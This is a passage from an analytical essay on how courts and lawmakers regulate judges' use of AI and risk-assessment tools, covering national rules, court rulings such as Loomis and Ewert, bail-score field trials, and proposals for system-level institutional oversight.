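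Spain's Royal Decree-law 6/2023 draws this distinction explicitly. In an *automated* act, a program acts without human intervention in the individual case. The decree-law allows this for procedural steps and simple rulings that need no legal interpretation, such as numbering the pages of a file, archiving a case or declaring that a judgment has become final. In an *assisted* act, software produces a full or partial draft that may support a judicial decision. The draft has no force until the competent judge or official validates it. The software may generate a draft only when the user wants one, and the user must be free to change all of it.

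The same system-level rules apply to both kinds of act. The criteria for automated decisions must be public and objective. A national technical committee may specify the programs, control their quality and, where appropriate, audit them and their source code. The decree-law allows these audits but doesn't guarantee that anyone will carry one out.

Italy's Law 132/2025 reserves more decisions for the judge. Whenever courts use AI, the judge alone decides how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and what order to make. At the system level, the justice ministry must authorise the testing and use of AI in the ordinary courts until the AI Act is fully implemented, so the EU's postponement has probably prolonged the ministry's role.

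Brazil has the most detailed scheme of this group. Resolution 615/2025 of the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of Brazil's courts, forbids tools whose results humans cannot review. It also forbids tools that use personality traits or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending as grounds for a judicial decision. High-risk tools, such as those that weigh evidence or reach conclusions on how the law applies to particular facts, need an impact assessment, regular audits and continuous monitoring. But the resolution treats software that drafts supporting text as low-risk, as long as a judge supervises it and settles the final version.

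That proviso allows lighter supervision of the system because judges review each case. This is sensible if they check drafts carefully, but if they don't, the court has neither effective case review nor full supervision of the system.

The Philippine Supreme Court adopted a framework for AI use in the judiciary on 18 February 2026 (Daily Tribune, *Supreme Court sets rules on AI use in Judiciary*, 2026). AI output must not be the sole basis of a ruling, and courts must assess a tool's risks before using it and then monitor and audit it, according to Daily Guardian's *PHL Supreme Court adopts AI rules*. "Sole basis" has the same weakness as "solely" in the GDPR, because a judge could arguably comply by adding one sentence of her own.

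Indian courts have also begun to regulate their own use of AI. In July 2025 the Kerala High Court barred district judges from using AI to reach findings or decide on orders. It also told courts to record each use of AI and how a human verified the result. A year later, India's Supreme Court ruled on what happens to a judgment if nobody has verified the AI's output.

### Two judgments on risk tools

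Courts have also had to decide what the law requires when a tool already in use may be inaccurate. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court answered by warning the judge. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A commercial tool called COMPAS rated him high risk on all its measures of reoffending, and the sentencing judge mentioned the rating when sending him to prison for six years. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score because the company kept its method secret, and that the score described groups and not him.

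The court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores as long as the score did not determine the sentence and the judge explained what else supported the sentence. The court also required any report containing the scores to include written warnings to judges that the method is a trade secret, that the scores rest on group data, that nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and that some studies had questioned whether the tool rates minority offenders as disproportionately risky.

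In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Canada's Supreme Court held the prison service responsible for checking the tools it used to assess prisoners' risk. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, argued that nobody had shown that five of these psychological and statistical tools worked for Indigenous prisoners. By statute, the service must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is as accurate as possible. The majority held that this duty covered the tools' results, and that the service had breached it because it had known about the concern for years and had done little about it.

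The court held that the service had to at least research whether the tools worked differently for Indigenous prisoners if it wanted to keep using them. Depending on the results, it might have to stop using them for this group. The court did not find that the tools were biased.

*Ewert* seems to offer the better remedy for a fault of this kind. A Wisconsin judge who reads the warnings learns that a score may exaggerate the risk posed by minority defendants, but not by how much, or whether it does so for the defendant before her. She cannot run a validation study to find out, but a prison service with thousands of records can. Ewert won only a declaration that the service had breached its duty. The ruling did not reopen past decisions about him, whereas Loomis at least had an appeal in which judges considered his sentence. The court also rejected Ewert's constitutional claims, and because the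 ruling interpreted a statute about prisons, it does not cover software used by Canadian courts.

### A judgment that cited a case nobody could find

In November 2025 a South African father asked the High Court in Johannesburg to let him move two children to a cheaper school. An acting judge refused, and later ordered that the children stay at their private school while the father tried to appeal. When he challenged that order, his lawyers checked the citations and listed 11 discrepancies. Some real cases had the wrong reference, and some quotations came partly from other judgments. The acting judge had also cited a case called *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA* in five paragraphs, but it didn't exist.

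In *FJL v TGO* (2026), all three appeal judges in the High Court of South Africa upheld the order. Two declined to discuss AI. The third, Ingrid Opperman, wrote that an AI "hallucination", or invented output, was the most plausible explanation for the missing case, but she made no finding that the acting judge had used AI. If she had been able to conclude that a machine was the true decision-maker, she would have held that this infringed the father's constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute. She considered that a judgment must reflect "the Judge's considered view".

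She then reconsidered the dispute under existing law and reached the same result. She also referred the acting judge to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers. *Acting judge told to explain possible AI 'hallucinations' in judgment* (Broughton, 2026) reports that Opperman found that the commission that disciplines permanent judges has no clear authority over acting ones.

Her remarks about machine decisions do not bind other courts, because they weren't necessary to decide the appeal. In *The right to a human judge*, the law firm Webber Wentzel expects them to be persuasive anyway, but doubts that litigants could enforce a right to a human judge. South African judges deliberate in confidence, nothing obliges them to disclose how they drafted a judgment, and courts presume that they keep their oath unless there is cogent evidence that they did not. In this case, Opperman could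 not say who or what had done the reasoning, even though the parties agreed on the list of errors and a librarian had confirmed it.

India's Supreme Court avoided that problem of proof. In a ruling of 2 July 2026 that the High Court of South Africa quotes at length, it declared that a decision relying on invented AI precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law". Courts must set it aside even if the invented material had no effect on the outcome. So a litigant only needs to show that the precedent is fake, not how the judge reasoned.

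The Indian rule is easier to apply but can be wasteful. Under it, the Johannesburg family might have had to start again even though all three appeal judges thought the ruling was correct. The rule also would not apply to a judge who adopted a machine's reasoning word for word, as long as every citation was real.

*The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) reports that a Quebec court was more willing to infer that a decision had been delegated to AI. The court reportedly set aside an arbitrator's award because invented authorities showed that he had in effect done so.

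The following table sorts these rules by what each duty attaches to.

| Law or judgment | Duty in the single case | Duty for the system | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No solely automated decision with serious effects, with three exceptions | Safeguards written into any law that authorises automation | In force; the July 2026 AI reform did not change it |
| EU AI Act | Notice and an explanation of the tool's role | Design for oversight, testing, impact assessment, monitoring | Duties for courts' tools due 2 December 2027 |
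| England and Wales, position statement | A judge reviews, verifies and approves each AI output | Approved tools, pilots, steering group | Judicial policy, not statute |
| England and Wales, 2022 Act | None before an automatic conviction; a court can set it aside | Ministers specify the offences and fines | Apparently unused |
| Spain, Royal Decree-law 6/2023 | A judge or official validates assisted drafts; none for simple automated steps | Public criteria; possible audit of the code | In force |
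| Italy, Law 132/2025 | The judge decides on law, facts, evidence and orders | Ministry authorises tools for now | In force |
| Brazil, Resolution 615/2025 | Humans can review every result | Risk classes; impact assessment and audits for high-risk tools | In force |
| Philippines, 2026 framework | AI is never the sole basis of a ruling | Risk assessment, monitoring, audit | Adopted February 2026 |
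| India, Supreme Court ruling | Courts set aside decisions that rely on invented precedents | None | Decided July 2026 |
| *Loomis* (Wisconsin) | Warnings to the judge; independent reasons for the sentence | None ordered | Decided 2016 |
| *Ewert* (Canada) | None ordered | Research into accuracy for Indigenous prisoners | Decided 2018; concerns prisons |
| *FJL v TGO* (South Africa) | The judge's own considered view | None ordered | Remarks not binding |

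### What counts as real review

The EU's data protection authorities gave the most useful definition of human involvement in their 2018 guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR. It has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The AI Act requires similar authority and competence but doesn't require the person to look at all the data in each case.

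Judges have also required that the reasons be the decision-maker's own, a rule they developed for human assistants before they had to consider AI. Milo recalls drafting an arbitration award in 1999 as an arbitrator's assistant. The losing side objected, but South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed to such help and the question was whether the arbitrator had exercised his own judgment. By that standard, a judge may start from a machine's draft if she then works through the issues herself.

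A judge who approves drafts after a 30-second glance would fail both tests, but her orders might still stand. In Spain she would have validated the draft, which is all the decree-law formally requires. In England she would have broken the rule on verification, but a litigant would struggle to show it. No law described here sets a minimum time for review, specifies how much of the underlying file a judge must read, or fixes the rate of agreement with drafts at which a court should suspect that its judges have stopped deciding.

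Disclosure would help a little. Webber Wentzel found no binding rule anywhere that requires judges to disclose their use of AI. In December 2025, a Council of Europe body issued non-binding guidelines that would give parties a right to know which parts of a decision had help from generative AI. New Zealand tells judges they need not disclose chatbot use, and Brazil leaves the choice to the judge. South Africa's draft policy would reportedly require judges to name the tool and describe any material contribution it made, but the policy was still unfinished in October 2026, according to *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026). An appeal court could check a judge's disclosure against the text of the judgment, but it still wouldn't know how carefully the judge had read the tool's output.

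## How well do judges catch an algorithm's mistakes?

Laws that require judges to verify an algorithm's output assume that judges can tell good output from bad. Researchers have tested this mostly in American bail hearings, because court records later show whether a released defendant returned to court or was accused of another crime.

Some mistakes in a score are easier to catch than others. If a clerk calculates the burglary defendant's score from another woman's record, her lawyer can find the mistake because the printout lists the criminal history behind the score. But even a correctly calculated score may put her in a high-risk group when she would have come to court, and nobody can identify that error on the day of the hearing.

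Nearly all the research concerns misleading scores, which are common. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools whose accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one defendant who misbehaved after release and one who didn't, such a tool gives the higher score to the one who misbehaved about two times in three.

### Two trials of the same score

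Dane County in Wisconsin ran the first randomised field trial of a pretrial risk score, the PSA, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Clerks calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). Either way, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job, family or record. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court.

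Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases. When the judge had the score, the decision matched the PSA's recommendation 75.5 percent of the time. That sounds like a judge who leans on the tool. But when the judge had not seen the score, the decision still matched 69.9 percent of the time, presumably because judges and the PSA both treat a long criminal record as a bad sign. Seeing the score therefore added less than six points of agreement. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the score followed it 70 percent of the time, but that figure fits the group who didn't see it.)

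The researchers then compared how often judges with and without the score made two kinds of error: requiring cash from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, and giving a signature bond to someone who went on to miss court or commit a crime. Nobody can observe how a person on cash bail would have behaved without it, but randomisation should give both groups the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If judges with the score give signature bonds to fewer of these people, they must be requiring cash from more of them. So the researchers could work out the difference in errors between the groups without knowing the total in either.

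In interim results from about 40 percent of the trial's cases, there was no significant difference in missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes, and judges did not reliably override the PSA in the right cases. Following the PSA every time would probably have been worse, because it would have required cash bail from more people for whom it was unnecessary, especially non-white defendants.

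Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) reported the full trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. New criminal activity followed in 28 percent of cases with the score and 27 percent without it. They offer two tentative explanations for the similar rates. Cash bail may hardly change behaviour, since they estimate it would deter only about 5 percent of defendants. The PSA also seems to have sorted people badly in this county, because defendants who scored high for risk of missing court missed it only slightly more often than those who scored low.

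Judges still shifted their decisions towards the score. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 percent got a signature bond when the judge saw the score, compared with 58 percent when the judge didn't. No judge could have seen from a single hearing how little the scores distinguished between defendants.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial of the PSA, with 9,855 cases from four Utah counties. Judges there decide from documents alone, without a hearing or arguments from lawyers. Their decisions were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations, whereas the Wisconsin decisions were more lenient. The table gives disagreements as a share of all cases in each group.

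| Trial group | Judge required cash, PSA recommended release | Judge released, PSA recommended otherwise | All disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, without the score | 9.4% | 20.7% | 30.1% |
| Wisconsin, with the score | 7.4% | 17.1% | 24.5% |
| Utah, without the score | 52.7% | 5.0% | 57.7% |
| Utah, with the score | 46.1% | 5.6% | 51.7% |

Utah judges departed from the recommendation in more than half of cases, even when they saw the score. Whether that makes them bad reviewers depends partly on values. Imai and colleagues show that the more harm one thinks unnecessary cash bail does, the stronger the case for giving judges the score, because seeing the score makes judges more lenient on average. Someone who worries mainly about new crime could reach a different conclusion from the same data.

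### Overrides by 62 bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, looked more directly at whether judges' overrides were good decisions. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's own tool recommended release or detention. Judges overrode it in 18 percent of cases, rejecting only 12 percent of its release recommendations but 54 percent of its detention recommendations.

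A lenient judge usually sees more released defendants misbehave than a strict one, regardless of how well each judges people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have followed if the tool had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. The judge had jailed some of those people, so their behaviour on release was unknown. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. The researchers used those judges' cases to estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved.

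On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of all the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

The successful judges made good use of information that the tool lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight than their colleagues to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court data show that they also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little. They became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence.

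Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a similar weakness among judges in an earlier study by Kleinberg and colleagues. Those judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48 percent risk. The current charge seemed to distract them, since they tended to release high-risk people facing a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious.

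The mid-Atlantic judges usually decided from a written report, before a video hearing of less than five minutes. A judge with time to question the defendant might do better. The estimates also assume that judges care only about preventing misconduct, as the law there requires. The researchers could estimate what share of judges beat the tool, but their figures for individual judges were too imprecise to show reliably which ones did. A chief judge who wanted to let only the best tenth override the tool could not rely on those figures to choose them.

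### Who gained and lost in Virginia

Sentencing is harder to assess than bail, because judges may properly consider blame and punishment as well as future crime. In 2003, Virginia introduced a risk tool intended to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to the tool, but that neither public safety nor incarceration rates detectably improved. The 2019 version of the paper also reports that people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

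Judges' departures from the tool help explain why so little changed. Young defendants benefited most clearly, because judges were systematically lenient to them despite their high risk of reoffending. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that marital status and employment also predicted leniency, and that the departures led to longer sentences for Black defendants.

A judge who keeps a 19-year-old out of prison may know that he is likely to reoffend but think him less to blame. It would be odd to say that she had caught or missed a mistake by the algorithm. The longer sentences for Black defendants are much harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias may explain them, although a correlation can't rule out differences between cases that the data didn't record.

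Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, sentences would have been shorter, fewer people would have gone to prison, and reoffending would have risen slightly. That was roughly what the legislature wanted from the tool.

### Why an override rate shows so little

Courts can easily count overrides, but the rate alone does not show whether judges are reviewing cases carefully or deferring to the algorithm out of automation bias. A judge who hardly ever overrides may have checked every case and agreed. Automation bias can lead a judge to follow bad advice against the evidence, for instance by jailing a man on a score of 6 when the file shows that half the convictions counted against him are his brother's. It can also lead a judge to skip the file because the software gave no warning.

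Suppose a tool gets 10 cases in 100 wrong, and two judges each override it in 10 cases. The first judge overrides it in exactly the 10 wrong cases, leaving no errors. The second picks cases at random and, on average, corrects one error and creates nine, leaving 18. Angelova and colleagues found a similar pattern in the mid-Atlantic city, where the judges who beat the tool and the judges who did worse overrode it at similar rates, and for defendants who looked similar on paper.

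Selective adherence, which means following advice only when it fits what one already thinks, is particularly hard to detect from an override rate. A judge who believes that young men from a certain neighbourhood are dangerous might cite the tool's score when it is high for one of them and dismiss it as crude when it is low. He would override the tool often enough to look independent, and when he followed it, the score would make his prejudice look scientific.

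Early data from Wisconsin may hint at selective adherence. Imai and colleagues found that the score may have led to more lenient decisions for women at every level of risk and stricter ones for high-risk men. They call the evidence only suggestive, and it does not establish what the judge believed about men and women beforehand, which a proper test would require.

Override rates also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a separate study of bail, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

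Advice can push judges towards leniency too. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that the predictions had not changed. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For example, if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that release was the official advice, which may help.

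### Do judges defer too much, or correct badly?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance and that risk tools have had modest effects at most. They cite frequent overrides, the scores' fading influence in Virginia, and a laboratory experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. A review of 22 observational studies found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending after courts adopted risk tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

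In a 2019 laboratory study, Green and Chen asked participants to predict defendants' behaviour. Those who saw an algorithm's prediction did better than those who didn't, but worse than the algorithm alone, so their adjustments must have made its predictions less accurate. The advice also affected high-risk Black and white defendants differently. The participants were not judges, and the field studies have largely superseded the experiment. But Green has since surveyed government policies and argued that people cannot perform the oversight those policies require.

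Both sides can be right, because Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mostly describe how often judges defer, whereas Green addresses how well people correct an algorithm. The mid-Atlantic judges rejected more than half of the tool's recommendations to detain, so they were hardly rubber-stamping them, but most of the judges chose badly which recommendations to override.

A high override rate doesn't rule out automation bias when a score is wrong. A judge could reject half of all recommendations and still miss every score that came from the wrong person's record. None of the field studies described here tested whether judges would notice a planted faulty score. Recommendations also seem to influence judges. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention.

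"Cannot" is too strong, though, because a tenth of judges in that city outperformed the tool and the Wisconsin decisions were better than the PSA's recommendations. The two results conflict less than they seem to. The mid-Atlantic tool predicted misconduct about as well as more sophisticated algorithms did, while the PSA seems to have predicted poorly in Dane County, so ignoring it there was less likely to make a judge's decisions worse. Angelova and colleagues also held the release rate constant, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues compared judges with the PSA's own recommendations, which were harsher. Part of the judges' advantage in Wisconsin may therefore come from a local policy that recommended cash bail too readily, which officials could change without asking judges to get better at spotting errors.

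### When the model follows the law more often than the judge

Bail judges and risk tools both predict behaviour, but for legal rulings the comparison is about who applies the law correctly. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, have tested this by taking experiments that other researchers ran on American federal judges and repeating them on language models.

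In one experiment, 31 judges decided a simulated war-crimes appeal after reading the trial judgment, the briefs and a precedent. The precedent supported upholding the conviction for half of them and reversing it for the other half. The defendant was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who had ridiculed the tribunal, which should have made no legal difference. The judges gave little weight to the precedent and tended to favour the sympathetic defendant. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was. It behaved much like the law students in a later round of the original research, and prompting it to imitate federal judges did not make it decide as the judges had.

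In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) then gave GPT-5 a more ordinary case that 61 federal judges had decided. A driver has badly injured his friend in a crash, and she is owed $750,000 for pain and suffering and similar losses. Kansas law would cap that sum at $250,000, but Nebraska law would not, and the judge must choose which law applies. If the court is in Wyoming, the judge must apply the law of the state where the crash happened. If it is in South Dakota, the judge must apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment's designers took to be the state where both friends live.

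GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro always gave the answer that the designers counted as correct. The judges gave it 52 percent of the time, about what guessing between the two possible answers would produce. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

The 52 percent needs careful interpretation because South Dakota's standard leaves room for discretion, so a judge who departed from the expected answer may not have made an error. Posner and Saran also note that legal realism, a tradition in legal thought, holds that judges depart from formal rules for moral and policy reasons. If such departures help the law develop and keep public acceptance, a model that never departs from the rules could endanger the rule of law. The judges also had only 50 minutes to decide a made-up case.

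Models don't do well at every judicial task either. Posner and Saran cite research in which older models answered the same legal question inconsistently, some of them in up to half of the queries. Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, an open language model, to decide the Wisconsin bail cases from the PSA's inputs. It would have required cash unnecessarily more often than the judges did. Llama 3 is an old model now, but knowing the law better may not help a newer model much, because bail depends on prediction and on how much risk to accept.

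Still, suppose that a model does apply the law more reliably than the judge who reviews it. To use invented numbers again, say it drafts 1,000 rulings on questions with two possible answers and gets 50 wrong, while a judge who decides the same cases separately gets 200 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree in 230 cases, and the judge will be right in 40 of them and the model in 190. If the judge's view always prevails, the number of wrong rulings will therefore rise from 50 to 200.

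The disagreements would still be useful, because those 230 cases contain 40 of the model's 50 errors. A second judge could review them, or the first could spend longer on them. But it would make little sense to assume that the judge is right whenever the judge and the model differ. The calculation is also based on the assumption that the only purpose of review is to apply the law correctly. A judge who is there to hear the parties or to show mercy may have other good reasons to reject a draft, at least where the law allows them.

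### How far the findings apply to drafted rulings

The judges in the original experiments decided the cases themselves and never checked a model's draft. A judge who got the crash case wrong on her own might get it right after reading a correct draft, because the draft would set out the rule. In another case, she might accept a wrong draft when she would have decided correctly without it.

The evidence on risk scores gives little reason to expect judges to resist bad drafts. A score is a single number, and judges in the Wisconsin trial reached decisions readily enough without it. A draft supplies the facts, the law, the reasoning and the result, so a judge who starts from it may never form her own view to compare it with. A draft also takes more work to reject, because the judge may then have to write the ruling herself, whereas she can override a score by choosing a different bail condition.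 Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review found little over-reliance, but it excluded document drafting.

Some errors in drafts, such as invented cases of the kind lawyers found in the Johannesburg judgment, should be easier to catch than a misleading score. But omissions are as hard to spot in a draft as in a summary.

As with override rates, measuring how much of each draft judges rewrite may not show a court how well they catch mistakes. A judge might polish every paragraph but leave the one wrong finding in place, while another might check everything and change nothing.

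Drafts are easier to study than bail decisions in one respect, though, because researchers can know in advance which drafts are wrong. A court could give 40 judges the same practice case, put a known error in half the copies, and count how many judges find it.

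## What would supervising the system as a whole consist of, and who would do it?

A court might test its judges by planting a faulty draft in a practice file and find that only half of them notice the fault. It could train the judges, but it could also improve the drafting tool, limit it to simpler cases or stop using it. System-level supervision gives somebody the authority to make those choices for the whole court, which no individual judge has.

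### Green's case against relying on the reviewer

Green (2022) makes the fullest argument for this shift in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world, of which 23 were laws or bills, eight were policy guidance, and ten concerned two contested kinds of American risk tool. One kind is used in criminal justice, and the other helps Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child neglect to investigate.

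Twenty of the documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, to rule out rubber-stamping.

Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. Restrictions on solely automated decisions don't cover most of the tools that anger the public, because a human already signs the decisions those tools inform. Discretion lets officials override the algorithm, which they usually do badly. The guidance suggests that "meaningful" involvement means a reviewer who can disagree with the algorithm, understands it and considers all the relevant information. But judges can already disagree. As for understanding, in some experiments explanations made people trust an algorithm more even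 when it was wrong, and in another, showing people how a model worked made them worse at catching its errors. Telling reviewers to consider all the relevant information doesn't reliably work either. Automation bias persists after training, and in simulated cases a risk score led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight than they otherwise would.

The policies' other flaw is that they make bad tools acceptable. If people assume that a judge will catch the errors, they don't have to ask whether the tool belongs in court. Agencies can also praise the algorithm when it works and blame the staff when it fails. Austria's employment service promoted its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion". After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy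 investigators, although he admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

Green sees the same evasion in *Loomis*, where Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. The score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to show it to judges if it may not change any.

Some people can oversee algorithms, as the better bail judges showed, so the claim that people cannot is too sweeping. Green cites an evaluation in which Allegheny County staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and he accepts that better design could help, such as requiring a judge to reach a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's advice. His point about bad tools is stronger because it would apply even if reviewers were perfect. If a court's use of scores is unjust, a judge who corrected every wrong score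 would not change that, and would make it harder for critics to argue that the court should drop the tool.

### Justify the tool, then ask the public

Green wants to replace reliance on human oversight with "institutional oversight", which has two stages. In the first, an agency must justify in writing its plan to use an algorithm. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police and predictive policing, would be banned however accurate the software is. For other uses, whether the agency may use the algorithm depends on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green considers an algorithm trustworthy if open and rigorous tests have shown it to be accurate and fair enough for what is at stake, whether or not people trust it.

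| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Humans decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | Humans decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, alone or with limited human supervision | Humans decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

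Germany's payment order probably belongs in the bottom left, because the program applies fixed rules to claims nobody has yet disputed. Green warns that too much human involvement in such decisions could make them worse. Bail belongs on the right, because a judge has to weigh a prediction against a person's liberty. A county that wanted a bail score would therefore need evidence that its judges decide better with the score than without it. The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found no such improvement.

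The agency would have to collect this evidence before using the tool on real people. Developers would start with quick, cheap laboratory tests on laypeople, then test the practitioners who will use the algorithm. The agency would also need a plan to monitor them afterwards. None of the policies in Green's survey required testing humans and the algorithm together before deployment.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and may not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body approves. Green offers two models. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments must report on any surveillance technology they want and get the city council's approval after a public meeting. When American federal agencies make regulations, they follow a "notice-and-comment" procedure in which they publish a proposal, take comments and explain how the final rule responds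 to them.

The council model is risky for courts. Councillors who vote on a bail tool may want to look tough on crime, and bail judges became more likely to follow advice to detain just before an election. Notice-and-comment seems safer, because a judicial body could keep the final decision but would have to answer the public's objections. The US federal courts already invite public comments on changes to their rules of procedure.

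Putting the burden of proof on the algorithm also has a drawback. Green would leave decisions to humans where evidence is lacking, but judges without software make mistakes too, so a long wait for proof is cautious only if the existing process is reasonably good.

### Why judges can't supervise the system alone

The EU's AI Act requires a court that uses a high-risk tool to assign competent people to oversee the tool, and the obvious candidates are the judges who use it. In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) examines whether judges suit this role, given their professional responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases. Banks concludes that the task is too big for judges to do by reviewing outputs one by one, and that courts should involve them in oversight in another way.

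For example, suppose a drafting tool misstates a notice period in one draft in 500, and 100 judges each receive 250 drafts a year. The tool will make the mistake about 50 times a year, but the average judge will encounter it only once every two years. A judge who corrects it will probably think it was a one-off slip. Someone who could see all 100 judges' corrections might recognise the pattern within a few months.

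Judges know things that software engineers don't, such as which missing fact would change a ruling. They could help set a tool's goals, write test cases and report faults, and no single judge would have to catch every error.

*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026) also argues that responsibility should not rest solely with judges, because they may lack full control over the software. It proposes dedicated oversight bodies that combine human design with human review. This combination makes practical sense because a judge who keeps correcting the same paragraph can't change the program, and the engineer who could may never hear about the corrections. A permanent body could also act after adoption, whereas the main check in Green's scheme comes before adoption.

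The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers having a person watch the system as it runs the most consequential kind of oversight, because that person can still intervene before an output takes effect. But they have to recognise that the output is wrong, and EDPS warns that simply adding a human does not ensure better outcomes.

### Due process through management

The idea that good management can make decisions fair predates most of this software. Lawyers had tried to protect welfare claimants mainly through hearings and appeals. In *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974), the American legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued that this was inadequate, because many people with good claims never appeal, and an agency can lose appeals without changing how it handles everyone else's claims. He thought due process should also require agencies that decide large numbers of claims to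 have a system of quality control, in which managers check decisions for accuracy, fairness and timeliness and deal with the causes of error.

Quality control fits automated payment orders well because it also covers debtors who never object. It is harder to apply to judges. A welfare manager can tell staff to decide claims differently, but nobody may give a judge that instruction.

Margot Kaminski, a law professor, argues for using both approaches in *Binary Governance* (2019), a study of how the GDPR regulates algorithms. Individual rights let people contest decisions and demand reasons. Audits and impact assessments can find errors and bias that no individual could see. She also thinks each approach supports the other. For example, much of the systemic regulation relies on companies to help regulate themselves, and people who exercise their rights can expose a company that does this badly.

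In later work with Rebecca Crootof and Nicholson Price, Kaminski criticised how lawmakers add humans to automated systems. *Humans in the Loop* (2023) argues that a human and a machine together may fail in new ways, for instance when the machine hands over a problem too late for the human to understand it. People commonly assume that the pair will have the strengths of both. The three authors want the law to regulate the human and the machine as one system, as it does with railways and nuclear reactors. They also want lawmakers to say what the human is there to do. A person correcting errors needs time and information, while one protecting a litigant's dignity may need to meet the litigant.

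On this view, a rule that a judge must review every draft should also specify what the review is for, how many drafts a judge may receive in a day and who will check that the arrangement works.

Outsiders also need a way to make supervisors act. In his Psyche essay, Huq proposes a right to appeal against a whole programme on the grounds that its software works badly in general, rather than that it got one person's facts wrong. The reviewer would ask whether the design produces many errors, whether those errors fall mainly on vulnerable groups, and whether the designer can justify the design given the best technology available. One of his examples is MiDAS, which Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. Between 2013 and 2015 it flagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent. About 85 percent of the flags were false, and individual appeals would have treated these as tens of thousands of separate mistakes.

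Huq would enforce this right through compulsory audits or an ombudsman, because he doubts that the people who complain are typical of those harmed. When an algorithm estimates exam grades, for example, appeals may raise the grades of wealthier children, while grades that were too high go uncorrected.

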